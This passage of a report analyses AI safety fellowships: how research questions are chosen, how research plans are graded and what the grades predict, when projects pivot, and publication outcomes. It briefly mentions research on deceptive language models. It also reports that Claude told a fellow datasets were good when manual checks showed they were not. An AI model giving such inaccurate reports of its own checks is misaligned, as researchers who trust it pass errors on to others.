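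It can also be hard to tell how free such a negotiation is. Rocket and colleagues noted that fellows sometimes hesitate to reveal problems to mentors, because mentors evaluate them for later stages of MATS and possibly for outside grants. The same worry could discourage a fellow from arguing for her own question. A research manager who doesn't evaluate her could help, for example by asking what she would work on if her mentor had no preference. A few fellows in summer 2023 switched streams to find a mentor who suited them better, but switching takes time and some courage.

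A program can also begin with a supervised project and move to an independent one. This order best fits the evidence on learning, since participants pick up practical skills before they have to rely on their own research taste. However, it takes longer, and the independent part gets cut first when time is short. MATS's extension phase follows this order only partly, because fellows use it to continue their existing projects, so many of them practice running a project but not choosing one.

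In Nanda's application task, applicants work independently first. He sees how they choose a problem while mistakes still do little harm, but the applicants he rejects have done that work without his supervision.

### How other fellowships do it

Five other fellowships use versions of these arrangements. Their recruitment pages show how differently programs of similar length can divide the choice of project between mentor and participant, though such pages will present each arrangement at its best.

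| Fellowship | Length | Source of the research question | When the mentor joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | A handful of projects that participants evaluate | With the project |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Mentors' pitches, which fellows help to shape | With the project |
| Astra | About 5 months | Host organization or mentor; a few fellows choose their own | Usually before the project |
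| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Mentor's research area | At the application stage |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Fellow's ideas, which staff help to develop | After the first ideas |

LASR Labs, a London program in which teams of three or four write a technical paper, uses its list of projects to give participants practice at judging research. According to *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*, participants spend the first week learning about several projects and criticizing them, with help from staff. They then state their preferences, and LASR forms the teams. LASR does this because two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. The exercise still leaves 12 weeks for the paper. However, participants do it before they have any results, so they learn whether they can defend a choice but not whether it was right.

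Anthropic's own fellowship assigns projects in a similar way to the stream it hosts at MATS. Its researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentors. The questions have to fit the company's research priorities, which gives mentors a strong reason to care about the results but makes the program a poor place to pursue a question that Anthropic considers unimportant.

Astra is a fellowship at Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. In the *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the host organization pitches projects after fellows have been paired with mentors, and each fellow then chooses one with her mentor. In the *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, most fellows work on their mentor's priorities, but a few pursue independent research on topics Constellation considers exceptionally important, such as preventing concentration of power.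 Constellation sets a high bar for this independent route, considering people with several years of full-time AI safety work, and supports them without a mentor.

Pivotal, a London fellowship, has diverged from ERA in how it pairs fellows with mentors. It used to select fellows first and find them mentors afterward. According to *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship*, Pivotal switched to a mentor-first approach so that projects would be well scoped from the start. Applicants could still ask to be matched with a mentor, but Pivotal encouraged anyone who wanted that to apply to ERA too.

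Pivotal hasn't left everything to mentors. In its call for summer 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*, it promised weekly help with scoping from a research manager and said that fellows "retain ownership of their research." Ownership could mean control over the direction or only rights to the finished work.

ERA still accepts fellows first. In ERA's *About the Fellowship*, staff promise to develop project ideas with the new cohort and then match each fellow with a mentor. Fellows can suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the final match. This order requires a large network of experts, because staff can't know which ones they will need until they have seen the ideas. The mentor also has no part in choosing the fellow and may have less of a stake in the fellow's project. ERA's research managers partly make up for this, since they are active researchers who can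 give feedback themselves.

ERA lasts only ten weeks but gives fellows the most freedom of the five programs, so a short program doesn't have to assign research questions. It interviews applicants in September and October for a January start, which leaves time to begin work on the ideas beforehand. This would be much harder if a program made offers two weeks before it started.

### Why existing figures can't settle the question

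Comparing the results of participants who chose their own questions with the results of those who didn't would be misleading if mentors give more freedom to people who would do well anyway. Astra openly does this with its independent route.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a program has 50 experienced participants and 50 newcomers. 70% of the experienced participants publish a paper, compared with 30% of the newcomers, and choosing their own question doesn't change either group's rate. Mentors let 40 of the experienced participants and 10 of the newcomers choose their own questions, and assign questions to everyone else.

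| | Experienced | Newcomers | Expected papers | Share who publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their own question | 40 | 10 | 28 + 3 = 31 | 62% |
| Received a question | 10 | 40 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 38% |

Free choice appears to raise the publication rate by 24 percentage points, although it has no effect at all.

Differences between mentors could bias the comparison in either direction. Letting fellows choose their projects will look worse than it is if mentors do so because they are too busy to help, and better than it is if the best mentors are the ones confident enough to do it.

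Adjusting for experience would help only a little, because MATS applications are a poor guide to how mentors later rate fellows. Two people with similar applications may differ a great deal. Comparing Pivotal's cohorts before and after its 2025 switch would at least hold the organization constant. But the mentors and applicants changed too, and AI research moves so fast that a year's difference could matter more than who proposed the project.

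### A comparison that would help

A program could learn more by randomly choosing whether each fellow works on her own question or her mentor's. Before the program started, each fellow would write one question and her mentor would write another for her. A reviewer would check that both were feasible, and the mentor would agree to supervise either before the program picked one. If a mentor had two fellows, one would work on her own question and the other on the mentor's, so that differences between mentors affected both groups equally.

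To test whether mentors' questions lead to better research, reviewers who didn't know where each question came from would rate the final write-ups. To test whether participants had learned to choose questions, each participant would write a new proposal six months later, in an area that neither they nor their mentor had worked on, and reviewers would rate those too. Participants who were assigned questions might produce better write-ups, while those who chose their own might write better proposals later. In that case, a program that mainly wants papers could reasonably assign questions, and one that mainly wants independent researchers could let participants choose.

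The program should also record how many hours each mentor spends with each fellow, without requiring those hours to be equal. If it required equal hours, it would learn whether mentors choose better questions but not whether they neglect questions they didn't choose. If it lets the hours vary and records them, it could see the overall effect and how much of it mentors' attention might explain.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

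$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference the program wants to detect, in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For half a standard deviation, about the gap between an average fellow and one who does better than 69% of the cohort, each group needs 63 people. MATS's summer 2026 cohort of 120 would almost have been large enough if every fellow had taken part and worked alone. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take 174 people in each group, or several cohorts.

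SPAR has more participants than MATS, but mentees on the same project share a question, so the sample size would be the number of projects. With about 130 projects in Spring 2026, SPAR would provide about the same precision as MATS. It would also have to recruit some teams before choosing their questions, which would change the program considerably.

Some fellows and mentors would decline to join the trial. A fellow might not want to risk losing a question she has wanted to answer for years, and a mentor with a deadline might need a particular experiment done. The trial would therefore leave out some of the people for whom ownership matters most. The program could follow them separately and report their results alongside the trial's, without treating the two groups as a fair comparison.

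Universities could run the same trial on a larger scale, since a big department may supervise hundreds of student projects a year and many supervisors already publish lists of topics. Comparing students who chose their topics with students who were given one, without randomizing, would have the same flaw as comparing fellows if supervisors give stronger students more freedom to choose. Even a randomized result might not fully apply to a fellowship, because a student with a year for her dissertation can recover from a poor choice that would use up most of a ten-week program.

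## What do research plan reviews check, and do their grades predict results?

Someone other than the proposer usually reviews a project plan, and how much the review can change depends on when it happens. AI Safety Camp reviews plans before recruitment, while MATS has traditionally reviewed them about halfway through the main phase. By then, a fellow in a ten-week program has spent about five weeks on her question, so the review comes too late to save that time if the reviewer thinks it was the wrong question. The review can still improve the second half of the project and affect whether she gets the time and money to continue afterward.

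If a reviewer doubts that AI developers will ever rely on lie detectors, a camp lead who learns this in October can still choose a different project, but a MATS fellow who learns it in week 5 will probably just write a better defense of her current one.

### What goes into a MATS plan

In Winter 2023-24, MATS required every fellow to submit a research plan and paid ten former fellows to grade the plans. Each plan could earn up to 20 points for its threat model, 40 for its theory of change, and 40 for its planned activities and outputs. The median total was 76 out of 100, and the section medians were 15, 32 and 32, which don't have to add up to the median total. MATS took this as a sign that most fellows could formulate and present a research plan effectively. But a score of 76 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same graders would have given an experienced researcher's plan.

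Scores had been similar the summer before, when a staff member and seven alumni gave the plans an average of 74. Rocket and colleagues report that fellows in that cohort lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change. Some fellows had neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't intend to apply for the extension phase, and some mentors had told fellows to put their research first.

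The winter cohort had a workshop and office hours on the research plan, both run by research managers, and a separate workshop on theories of change. The median fellow then got 80% of the points for theory of change, the same as for planned activities. The workshops may have helped, but MATS had also updated the assignment and used more graders.

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for the summer 2024 cohort, seems to be the latest public version. Staff asked for two to five pages, which they estimated would take five to eight hours to write, and let teams submit a single plan. The three sections were worth the same number of points as in the winter.

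For the threat model, graders consider how much the proposed work could reduce the risk, how feasible that is, and how few other people are working on it. For the theory of change, they look for a reasonable path from the research to reducing the risk, an honest account of the assumptions, and some thought about what could go wrong, including misuse of the results. For the planned activities, they check that the experiments and outputs are specific and that the fellow has enough time, mentorship and money for computing to complete them. They also want a timeline, with some idea of how it would change if the experiments fail.

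### How an invented plan would score

The MATS fellow testing whether an English lie detector works in French might find by week 5 that its accuracy on one model drops from 90% in English to 70% in French. She might then propose to spend the rest of the program finding out why and testing whether training the detector on several languages fixes the drop. The scores below are guesses at what a fairly strict grader might give her.

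| Section | What earns points | What loses points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | She explains that a deceptive model could go unnoticed in any language where the detector fails | She claims that nobody else is working on this but hasn't checked | 14 of 20 |
| Theory of change | She traces the steps from a published failure to better detectors, and admits that developers may never rely on them | She doesn't consider that a list of weak languages could help someone evade the detector | 29 of 40 |
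| Planned activities and outputs | She names the models, the test statements and the paper she wants to write | She promises to repair the detector in 12 languages in five weeks, with no alternative if the repair fails | 27 of 40 |

Her total is 70, a little below the winter median. She could raise it by cutting the number of languages from 12 to three and planning to publish the cause of the failure if she can't repair it. Both changes would also improve the project. A paragraph about misuse would earn points too, but it might not change anything she does.

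Clear writing helps a lot with this rubric because many of its questions are about whether the plan explains or mentions something. Only a few require judging the substance, such as whether the proposed mechanism is reasonable and whether there is enough time. Fellows can also get help with the form. One mentor in the winter cohort was grateful for a research manager's help with the fellow's reports, because the manager knew better what structure MATS expected. The grade therefore partly reflects how well the fellow or the research manager understood the assignment.

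The rubric sets no point values within a section, so two graders who both notice the promise about 12 languages could take off different amounts for it, such as five points and 15.

The weighting also favors important projects over feasible ones, since 60 of the 100 points depend on why the research matters and 40 on whether the fellow can do it. The study of chatbots and exclamation marks could earn nearly all of the 40 points for planned activities and still score below 50, because it has no serious threat model or theory of change. An attempt to build a general deception detector in ten weeks might lose most of those 40 points and still score in the sixties. This weighting makes sense if MATS wants to know which research deserves more funding, but it is less useful for warning fellows who won't finish on time.

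None of the rubric's questions is about what the fellow has found so far, which is surprising for a halfway review. The drop from 90% to 70% is the best evidence that her project is worth continuing, but it can raise her score only indirectly, for example by making the rest of the plan look more feasible.

### What MATS uses the plans for

Rocket and colleagues gave three reasons for requiring the plans. Writing one gives fellows practice in research strategy, makes it easier to apply for a grant, and provides evidence for deciding who gets an extension.

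Writing the plan as practice takes eight hours, or 2% of a ten-week program, and staff told the summer 2024 cohort that the assignment shouldn't get in the way of research. They encouraged fellows to consult their mentors and research managers and to share drafts, but promised feedback on the submitted plan only "by the end of the summer program." Comments that arrive that late can't improve fellows' work in the main phase, so any benefit to that work has to come from writing the plan and discussing drafts of it.

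Plan grades were one of MATS's three criteria for the 2024 extension, although MATS also said they informed these decisions only occasionally. In summer 2024, the mentor's assessment was still the main criterion, and fellows were to assume that their mentor would read the plan and take it into account. MATS (2026) told applicants in January that extension decisions depend on mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the program's milestones, which in the past have been a project proposal or research plan and a presentation. Blind review should reduce favoritism, but graders in such a small field may still recognize a project. MATS accepts most extension applicants, so the grade probably matters only in borderline cases.

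Staff designed the research plan to resemble their idea of an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund. In Winter 2023-24, many fellows reused parts of their plans in applications to the fund. The fund received 42 applications from the cohort for the extension phase and funded 30 (71%). Five other fellows already had grants they could use.

This is a high success rate, but it doesn't show that the plans caused it. Every fellow had to write a plan, so there is no comparison group of fellows who applied without one. The applicants might have done nearly as well without the plan, because they had also won a place at MATS, worked with an established researcher, and had results to describe. Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's grantmakers, had also held a workshop for them on how the fund makes decisions.

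MATS found that far fewer fellows saw grant writing as an obstacle to their careers by the end of the winter program, and it credited the updated plan and related workshops. At the start, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a proposal, and at the end 82% felt confident. But the figures were almost the same the previous summer, before the update, at 70% and 80%. The update therefore seems to have added little to fellows' confidence, though these figures don't measure the quality of their applications.

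The overlap between the plan and the grant application also complicates extension decisions. MATS valued outside funding because it meant someone external had evaluated the fellow's research. But if she used much the same text for her plan and her grant application, a persuasive theory of change could earn her both a good grade from the alumni and a grant from the fund, and MATS would count these as two points in her favor. The fund's decision was less independent of the plan grade than it looked, but it was still a useful check, since the fund turned down 12 of the 42.

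### Comparing grades with later results

If the grades measure something important, fellows with better plans should tend to do better in other ways. The main figures come from the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, dated May 10, 2026. It may well be genuine, since it reads like an internal document and uses data that outsiders wouldn't normally have. But it is hosted on a website separate from MATS's own, and MATS doesn't seem to have published or confirmed it.

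Its commentary also doesn't always match its numbers. According to one of its pages, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, applications explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the page's table shows 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. The figures on research plans are therefore unconfirmed, and no decision about the plans should depend on them alone.

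Those figures are in *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, which compares plan scores with mentors' ratings of fellows and with fellows' later publications. Different cohorts called the plan a Scholar Research Plan (SRP) or a Final Research Plan (FRP). The page covers the three cohorts before summer 2026, apparently winter 2024-25, summer 2025 and early 2026.

Because the rubric changed between cohorts, a score of 80 in one can't be compared with an 80 in another. The analysis avoids this problem by using rank correlations within each cohort. To calculate one, put the fellows in order of their plan scores, put them in order of their mentors' ratings, and see how closely the two orders agree. If nobody is tied, the formula is

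$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of fellows and $d$ is the difference between a fellow's two positions. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose the fellows with the five best plans, from first to fifth, come second, first, fourth, third and fifth in their mentors' ratings. Four of them have moved one place, so $\sum d^2$ is 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8.

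The correlations in the analysis are much lower. The analysis gives no margins of error for them, but a rough 95% interval for each is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

which gives the ranges in brackets.

| Cohort | Plan score and mentor rating | Fellows | Plan score and having a publication | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.44) | 72 | 0.08 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 76 |
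| 8.0 | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.30) | 98 | −0.03 (−0.23 to 0.17) | 100 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 (−0.15 to 0.27) | 86 | 0.04 (−0.17 to 0.25) | 87 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.23, is weak. If the scores follow roughly a bell curve, then in a random pair of fellows from that cohort, the one with the better plan would also have the better mentor rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the latest cohort, the figure is 52%.

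The unnamed author emphasized that the correlation with mentors' ratings fell from one cohort to the next and was weakest for the newest and most ambitious rubric. The data are too limited to support a trend. The difference between 0.23 and 0.06 is only about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

The three correlations with publications and the three with the number of publications all lie between −0.04 and 0.08. The author also described the correlations with publications as "generally positive," and two of the three in each set are above zero. But all six are better described as close to zero, with intervals wide enough to allow a weak relationship in either direction.

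### Why the correlations might be so low

The most obvious explanation is that the grades, the ratings or both are noisy. Random errors in two measurements make the correlation between them look smaller than it is. As an approximation,

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences. If half of the variation in plan grades were real and 60% of the variation in mentors' ratings, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.22. Those reliabilities are invented, but MATS could easily estimate the one for grades by giving a sample of plans to two graders who don't see each other's scores. Noise wouldn't be much of an excuse for using the grades, however. If a grade depends heavily on who happens to read the plan, it is a poor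 basis for deciding about one fellow even if good planning matters.

Mentors' ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors have different standards and priorities, as Rocket and colleagues pointed out, so a strict mentor's best fellow may rank below a generous mentor's average one. The 2026 analysis averages four scores to get each rating, for skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. But *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these scores. Its author calls this a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a fellow raises all four scores. However, some fellows may be good at all four, which would produce the same pattern.

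Mentors rate a person, while the alumni grade a document that is largely about whether a project matters. An excellent programmer could get a high rating from her mentor and a poor grade for a plan with a weak theory of change, and both could be right. Her mentor may even have chosen the research question. A low correlation means that MATS couldn't use the grades in place of the ratings, or the reverse, but it doesn't prove that the grades are useless, because the correlation would also be low if the two measure different things.

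Some strong fellows may also have submitted poor plans on purpose. In summer 2023, some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding, and fellows who win grants early are probably better than average. If this also happened in the later cohorts, it would have lowered the correlations. But a mentor who read a fellow's plan before rating her might have been influenced by it, which would have raised the correlations.

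Selective admission probably lowers these correlations, as it does for the programming test, because the admitted fellows are fairly similar. The same rubric might still separate good plans from bad ones at a program that admits a wider range of people.

Another problem with using publications to test the grades is that papers take time. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that only 12 of the 87 fellows in the latest of the three cohorts had published anything. It gives them about six months to publish, but the cohort seems to have begun in January 2026, in which case barely four months had passed since its first day. With 75 fellows tied at zero, the correlation would have been only about 0.6 even if the grades had ranked the 12 who published above everyone else. The cohort's actual correlation of 0.04 is therefore very weak evidence of how its plans will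 eventually turn out.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the two earlier cohorts. According to the same page, 56 of 73 fellows in one and 57 of 96 in the other had published, yet the correlations were still near zero. But publications range from minor to major papers, and neither whether a fellow published nor how many publications they had shows whether the research reduced a risk, which is what most of the plan's points are for.

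The analysis recommended keeping the plan to make fellows think their projects through, but not substituting its score for the mentor's opinion. This is reasonable even if the exact correlations turn out to be wrong, because fellows could benefit from writing a plan even when grading it isn't useful. If the exercise improved every fellow's project by the same amount, those with high grades would gain no more than those with low ones, and the correlation would be zero. To find out whether writing the plan helps, MATS would have to let some fellows skip it and compare their projects with everyone else's.

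## When do projects change direction during a program, and who decides?

A fellow can write a good research plan and find a week later that her experiment doesn't work. She might then narrow the question, change the method, replace the question or look for another mentor. Only changing the method and replacing the question are pivots, but any of the four can take time and require someone else's agreement.

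Changes of direction differ in how much of her work the fellow can keep. If the fellow with the French lie-detector test drops every model but one, she narrows her question and can still use everything she has built. If the probe gives unusable results and she tries to catch lies by asking the model follow-up questions instead, she changes her method but keeps her test statements. If she gives up on lie detection and studies how models respond to flattery, she starts again with almost nothing. She may also need a new mentor, because the old one agreed to supervise work on lie detectors.

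Projects often narrow so gradually that nobody decides on the change at any one moment. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a fellow recalls sending experts in AI governance and law a document that took 15 to 20 minutes to read. The fellow discussed the experts' comments in weekly meetings with a mentor, and the research question slowly became more concrete.

### Who can approve a change

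At MATS, the fellow and mentor generally agree on the project between them, so they can presumably change it the same way. MATS doesn't seem to have published any rule that staff must approve a new question. To change mentor, a fellow would need the agreement of the new mentor and probably of staff, who allocate places to each mentor. Fellows occasionally changed stream in summer 2023, but Rocket and colleagues didn't say who approved those changes.

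At SPAR, mentors decide when a project changes direction. In an earlier round, SPAR promised them "complete control" over how they managed their projects. Mentees have some influence at the start, when each group defines its plan and objectives, according to SPAR's *Program Overview* for autumn 2025. At AI Safety Camp, the project lead decides how to change direction. Neither program's rules for accepting proposals cover research questions that change later, so a mentor or lead who replaces the question in week 4 could be running a project that the organizers never screened.

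SPAR's midterm report is the most obvious occasion for a team to reconsider its project's direction. SPAR requires the report because it wants projects to have legible outputs. The team writes it together in the style of an informal research paper, so a team without results will notice while writing it. But SPAR doesn't say that staff use the report to approve or stop projects. It also scheduled a separate feedback report within a few days of the midterm report, presumably to learn how mentors and mentees were getting on.

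In that earlier round, the midterm report was due on April 12 and the first projects finished on May 20. A mentee working ten hours a week would have had about 54 hours left, less than a week and a half of full-time work. That is enough time to narrow a question or try another method, but rarely enough to answer a new question. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* also offers teams the option of continuing after the official end date.

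### How mentors learn that something is wrong

Mentors rely on fellows to report problems, but fellows may hide problems from someone who evaluates them. In summer 2023, MATS therefore kept its coaching service, Scholar Support, separate from anyone who evaluated fellows. Fellows chose whether to book meetings, and ten of them accounted for half the hours. The separation protected fellows, but a fellow could discuss a failing project with a coach for weeks without her mentor knowing.

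That autumn, MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow supervised by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. The staff member asked how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, whether the fellow's computing needs had changed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a weekly report to him. Perez said the notes were adding "almost all of the value" of his individual check-ins. The staff member, who spoke to all of his fellows, could also notice when several had the same problem. MATS made research management its main form of support in Winter 2023-24 and offered it to everyone by default in the extension that followed.

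Research managers' reports to mentors partly undo the benefit of separating the two roles. MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, but one winter mentor valued the updates as a way to catch anything the fellow didn't say directly. A fellow who knows this may become as guarded with the research manager as with the mentor.

Most mentors still thought the arrangement helped. One said that without a research manager, they would have noticed small problems and dissatisfaction much later, or not at all. Another switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on fellows' feedback. A third thought they would probably have settled on the same research direction without a manager, but more slowly.

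MATS asked both groups to estimate what research management had been worth to them.

| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Median value, as an equivalent grant | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Median extra productive hours | 10 | 4 |
| Median increase in what they accomplished | 10% | 10% |

Ten hours is 2.5% of a 400-hour program, yet the median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more. Both figures could be right if research managers mainly helped fellows drop unpromising work sooner. But these are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, which people aren't good at making.

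Mentors probably couldn't have replaced the service just by trying harder. Of the mentors who answered, 57% said they would probably not have spent the extra time, and only 7% of fellows thought their mentors would have provided better support. However, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience. This experience matters for pivots because a manager can easily learn that a fellow has been stuck for three weeks, but needs experience to tell whether the question is hopeless or the code has a bug. MATS said that research experience would be a key factor in hiring more managers.

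Fellows also have to notice problems themselves, and relying on AI assistants can make this harder. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a fellow from the early 2026 cohort describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check datasets. Claude would report that a dataset was good when a manual check showed that the examples didn't clearly display the trait under study. A fellow who trusted such a report would pass the mistake on to her mentor and research manager.

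### Did the winter fellows pivot less?

MATS has published one conclusion about how often fellows pivot, based on a survey about careers. At the end of summer 2023, 75% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, up from the start of the program. At the end of Winter 2023-24, over 60% named it, down from the start of that program. MATS thought this suggested that winter fellows had focused more on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work," and said this matched staff's anecdotal experience.

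This is an inference because MATS published no count of pivots for either cohort. It also combines changing questions with pursuing publishable work, which are different habits. A fellow can change her question twice and still finish with a publishable result, or work on one unpublishable question for ten weeks.

The most obvious rival explanation is that winter fellows had a quarter more time to produce something publishable, even if they changed direction just as often, because their research phase lasted ten weeks instead of eight. Research management, which was new that winter, may also have helped fellows finish without affecting their choice of question. Mentors may have made a difference too, since most of the winter mentors were new. In summer 2023, fellows who stopped worrying about their publication record during the program tended to credit more of MATS's value to their mentors.

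The difference could also come from what fellows knew at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggested that the summer increase came from fellows discovering obstacles they had underestimated, noticing new ones as they overcame others, or turning to careers with different requirements. If winter fellows already knew how much publications mattered, fewer of them would have started to worry about publications during the program.

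Chance could account for some of the difference. If the winter figure was 62% and 60 people answered each survey, the gap between the two cohorts at the end was 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16.

MATS could check its explanation with little extra work. Research managers already ask fellows every week how their projects are going, so they could also record the date and reason for every change of question or method. MATS could then see whether fellows who changed direction often, or late, published less.

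### The cost of a pivot in weeks 2, 5 and 8

Suppose a fellow in a ten-week program replaces her research question and needs a week to choose and try out another. She also needs a week at the end to write up and present her results, or longer if she wants to write a paper. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez estimates that writing a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more, partly because writing reveals missing experiments, and that beginners take the longest.

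| She pivots at the end of | Weeks left | Research time with a one-week write-up | Research time with a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 8 | 6 weeks | 3–5 weeks |
| Week 5 | 5 | 3 weeks | 0–2 weeks |
| Week 8 | 2 | None | None, and the paper finishes 1–3 weeks late |

A fellow who changes her research question at the end of week 2 can still do a substantial project. By the end of week 5, she should choose a much smaller question than the one she is leaving, and the research plan she submits around then may already be out of date. After week 8, she has no time to research a new question. At every stage, changing the method takes less time than changing the question if she can keep her data and code.

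The weeks she has already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because she can't get them back. What matters is the likely value of the weeks that remain. If $p$ is the chance of getting a result in time and $v$ is how much the result would be worth, she should switch when

$$p_{\text{new}}\,v_{\text{new}} > p_{\text{old}}\,v_{\text{old}}.$$

Suppose a fellow has a 10% chance, at the end of week 5, of answering her original question, and the answer would be worth 100 points. A smaller question would be worth 50, but she would have a 50% chance of answering it. Switching is worth 25 points on average and continuing is worth 10. By week 8 she no longer has time for the smaller question, so switching to it is worth about zero. But she could spend the last two weeks writing a clear account of why her approach failed. If that is worth 20 points and she is nearly certain to finish it, it is better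 than both alternatives.

A fellow is therefore often right to abandon a question in week 8, though usually not to start another. If she discovers that her main result came from a bug, more experiments built on it are worthless. A late change also makes more sense if she expects an extension of 6 to 12 months, because staying with a bad question could waste most of a year. But she needs her mentor's endorsement to get the extension, so she has to convince the mentor that stopping was good judgment.

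Perez tells researchers that it is "totally fine and great" to switch projects when they reach diminishing returns. He thinks people get tunnel vision about their current direction and usually find plenty of exciting alternatives once they talk to others. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher* likewise advises beginners to be "willing to pivot quickly". This doesn't have to conflict with MATS's concern about repeated pivots, because Perez also wants people to find out early whether an idea is promising. He recommends starting a project by trying ideas with experiments that take a day or less, so that a researcher can reject several questions in the time others take to set up one. His advice is for experiments on language models, though, and a fellow working on a mathematical theory may have no one-day test.

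### Two projects dropped in three weeks

A three-person team in MATS's second cohort changed its question twice before settling on one. As the team recounts in *How (not) to choose a research project*, it first looked for a general method of turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into precise mathematical definitions. The team hoped the method would eventually work for concepts that matter to alignment, such as agency. Its mentor, John Wentworth, called the idea "the best he's heard yet." After reading a book on probability theory and talking to another researcher, the team decided the idea was a bad project.

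The team's next idea was to find a better version of information theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asked for a concrete example of how this would help solve alignment. The team didn't have a good one and dropped the project. It then chose to study how reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, hoping to learn what makes a model behave more like an agent.

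The team lost less than three weeks to the changes and ended with a clear account of what had gone wrong. The first two ideas gave the team few ways to discover its mistakes. To test the method for defining concepts, for example, the team would have had to ask people to use it and then judge their definitions. The third project at least involved experiments on real models, though it is less certain that its question was better. One commenter argued that nobody could yet define "agentiness" well enough to separate it from everything else that training changes, and suggested starting with much simpler models.

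Wentworth's praise turned out to mean little. The team later explained that its idea was among the first he had looked at in that cohort and that the others were even worse. Outside critics asked whether the project was any good at all, without comparing it to the others.

Wentworth had also formed the first teams by drawing names from a hat. The members accepted their assignments until somebody pointed out that they could ask for a change, and Wentworth readily agreed. Other fellows may put up with a poor match because they don't know they can ask.

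### Five weeks without a fixed project

The early 2026 fellow belonged to Team Shard, a MATS stream that plans for changes of direction. Fellows there spent about five of the program's 12 weeks exploring ideas and testing them with small experiments to see which ideas might fail. As far as the fellow could tell, most other teams spent no more than two. Every Thursday, the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments to their mentors and plan the next week's. These meetings often ended experiments, and the fellow found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. But a weekly review limits the wasted work to a few days, while a problem found in a midterm report may have wasted six weeks.

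The fellow also avoided two dead ends by learning from others at dinner that people elsewhere were already pursuing the same ideas. Perez would probably have been slower to drop those ideas. He says that junior researchers tend to overestimate how close other people's work is to their own, and that when somebody really has published first, they can build on the results. That is good advice for someone with a year, but with seven weeks left and another group about to publish, choosing something else is usually safer.

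### A change that didn't work

Jay Bailey, a software engineer, changed research areas after his first stay at MATS. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he says the projects that one of his mentors, Owain Evans, had planned weren't ready when he arrived. While he waited, he and another fellow tested whether asking GPT-3 to reason step by step made it better at deception. They found that it did and wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish it in case it helped others build more capable AI. Bailey disagreed but accepted the decision. Afterward, he felt less inclined to start anything on his own and didn't get much done in the rest of the program.

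Bailey then moved into interpretability and entered Nanda's selection process. For the two-week sprint, he joined a younger partner who already had a project. Because of their time zones, the partner started each day first, and Bailey struggled to keep up. After a week, the partner decided that they should split up and each build on the shared work alone. With half the time gone, Bailey had to direct the research himself. He had no idea what to do next and gave up after a couple of days. His former partner got into the program.

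Bailey later called the split the best thing that could have happened to him. He thinks that if they had both got in, he would have spent two unproductive and miserable months on work that didn't suit him. His problem was the kind of research, so another interpretability question probably wouldn't have helped.

By then Bailey had accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project with Joseph Bloom, another researcher. That project also began badly, until they changed Bailey's role. Bloom kept the analysis and gave Bailey small engineering tasks that would otherwise have had to wait. Bloom may have been better at both kinds of work, but dividing it this way left him more time for the research, where his advantage was greatest. When they published their results, the analysis was almost entirely Bloom's, and Bailey had made or improved many of the figures.

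## Which projects led to publications or careers?

AI Safety Camp lists what individual projects produced, but none of the four programs has published an analysis of which kinds of project do best. They mostly report how many participants have published something and how many work in AI safety. These counts help someone decide whether to apply, but they are much less useful for choosing a project, because a participant may publish a paper unrelated to her fellowship, and a single paper by a four-person team adds four people to the count of published participants.

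| Participants | Source and date | People covered | Published | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | MATS survey, early to mid 2024 | 72 (46% replied) | 68%, counting blog posts | 78% in alignment work |
| MATS, 2024 extension | MATS surveys and interviews, up to December 2024 | 18 of 36 in the follow-up | About 75%, counting blog posts and code | 61% full time in AI safety |
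| MATS alumni | MATS survey, third quarter of 2025 | 106 of 123 replies | 64% | No reliable figure |
| MATS, winter 2023-24 to summer 2025 | Publication tracker, May 2026 | 295 | 69% | Not covered |
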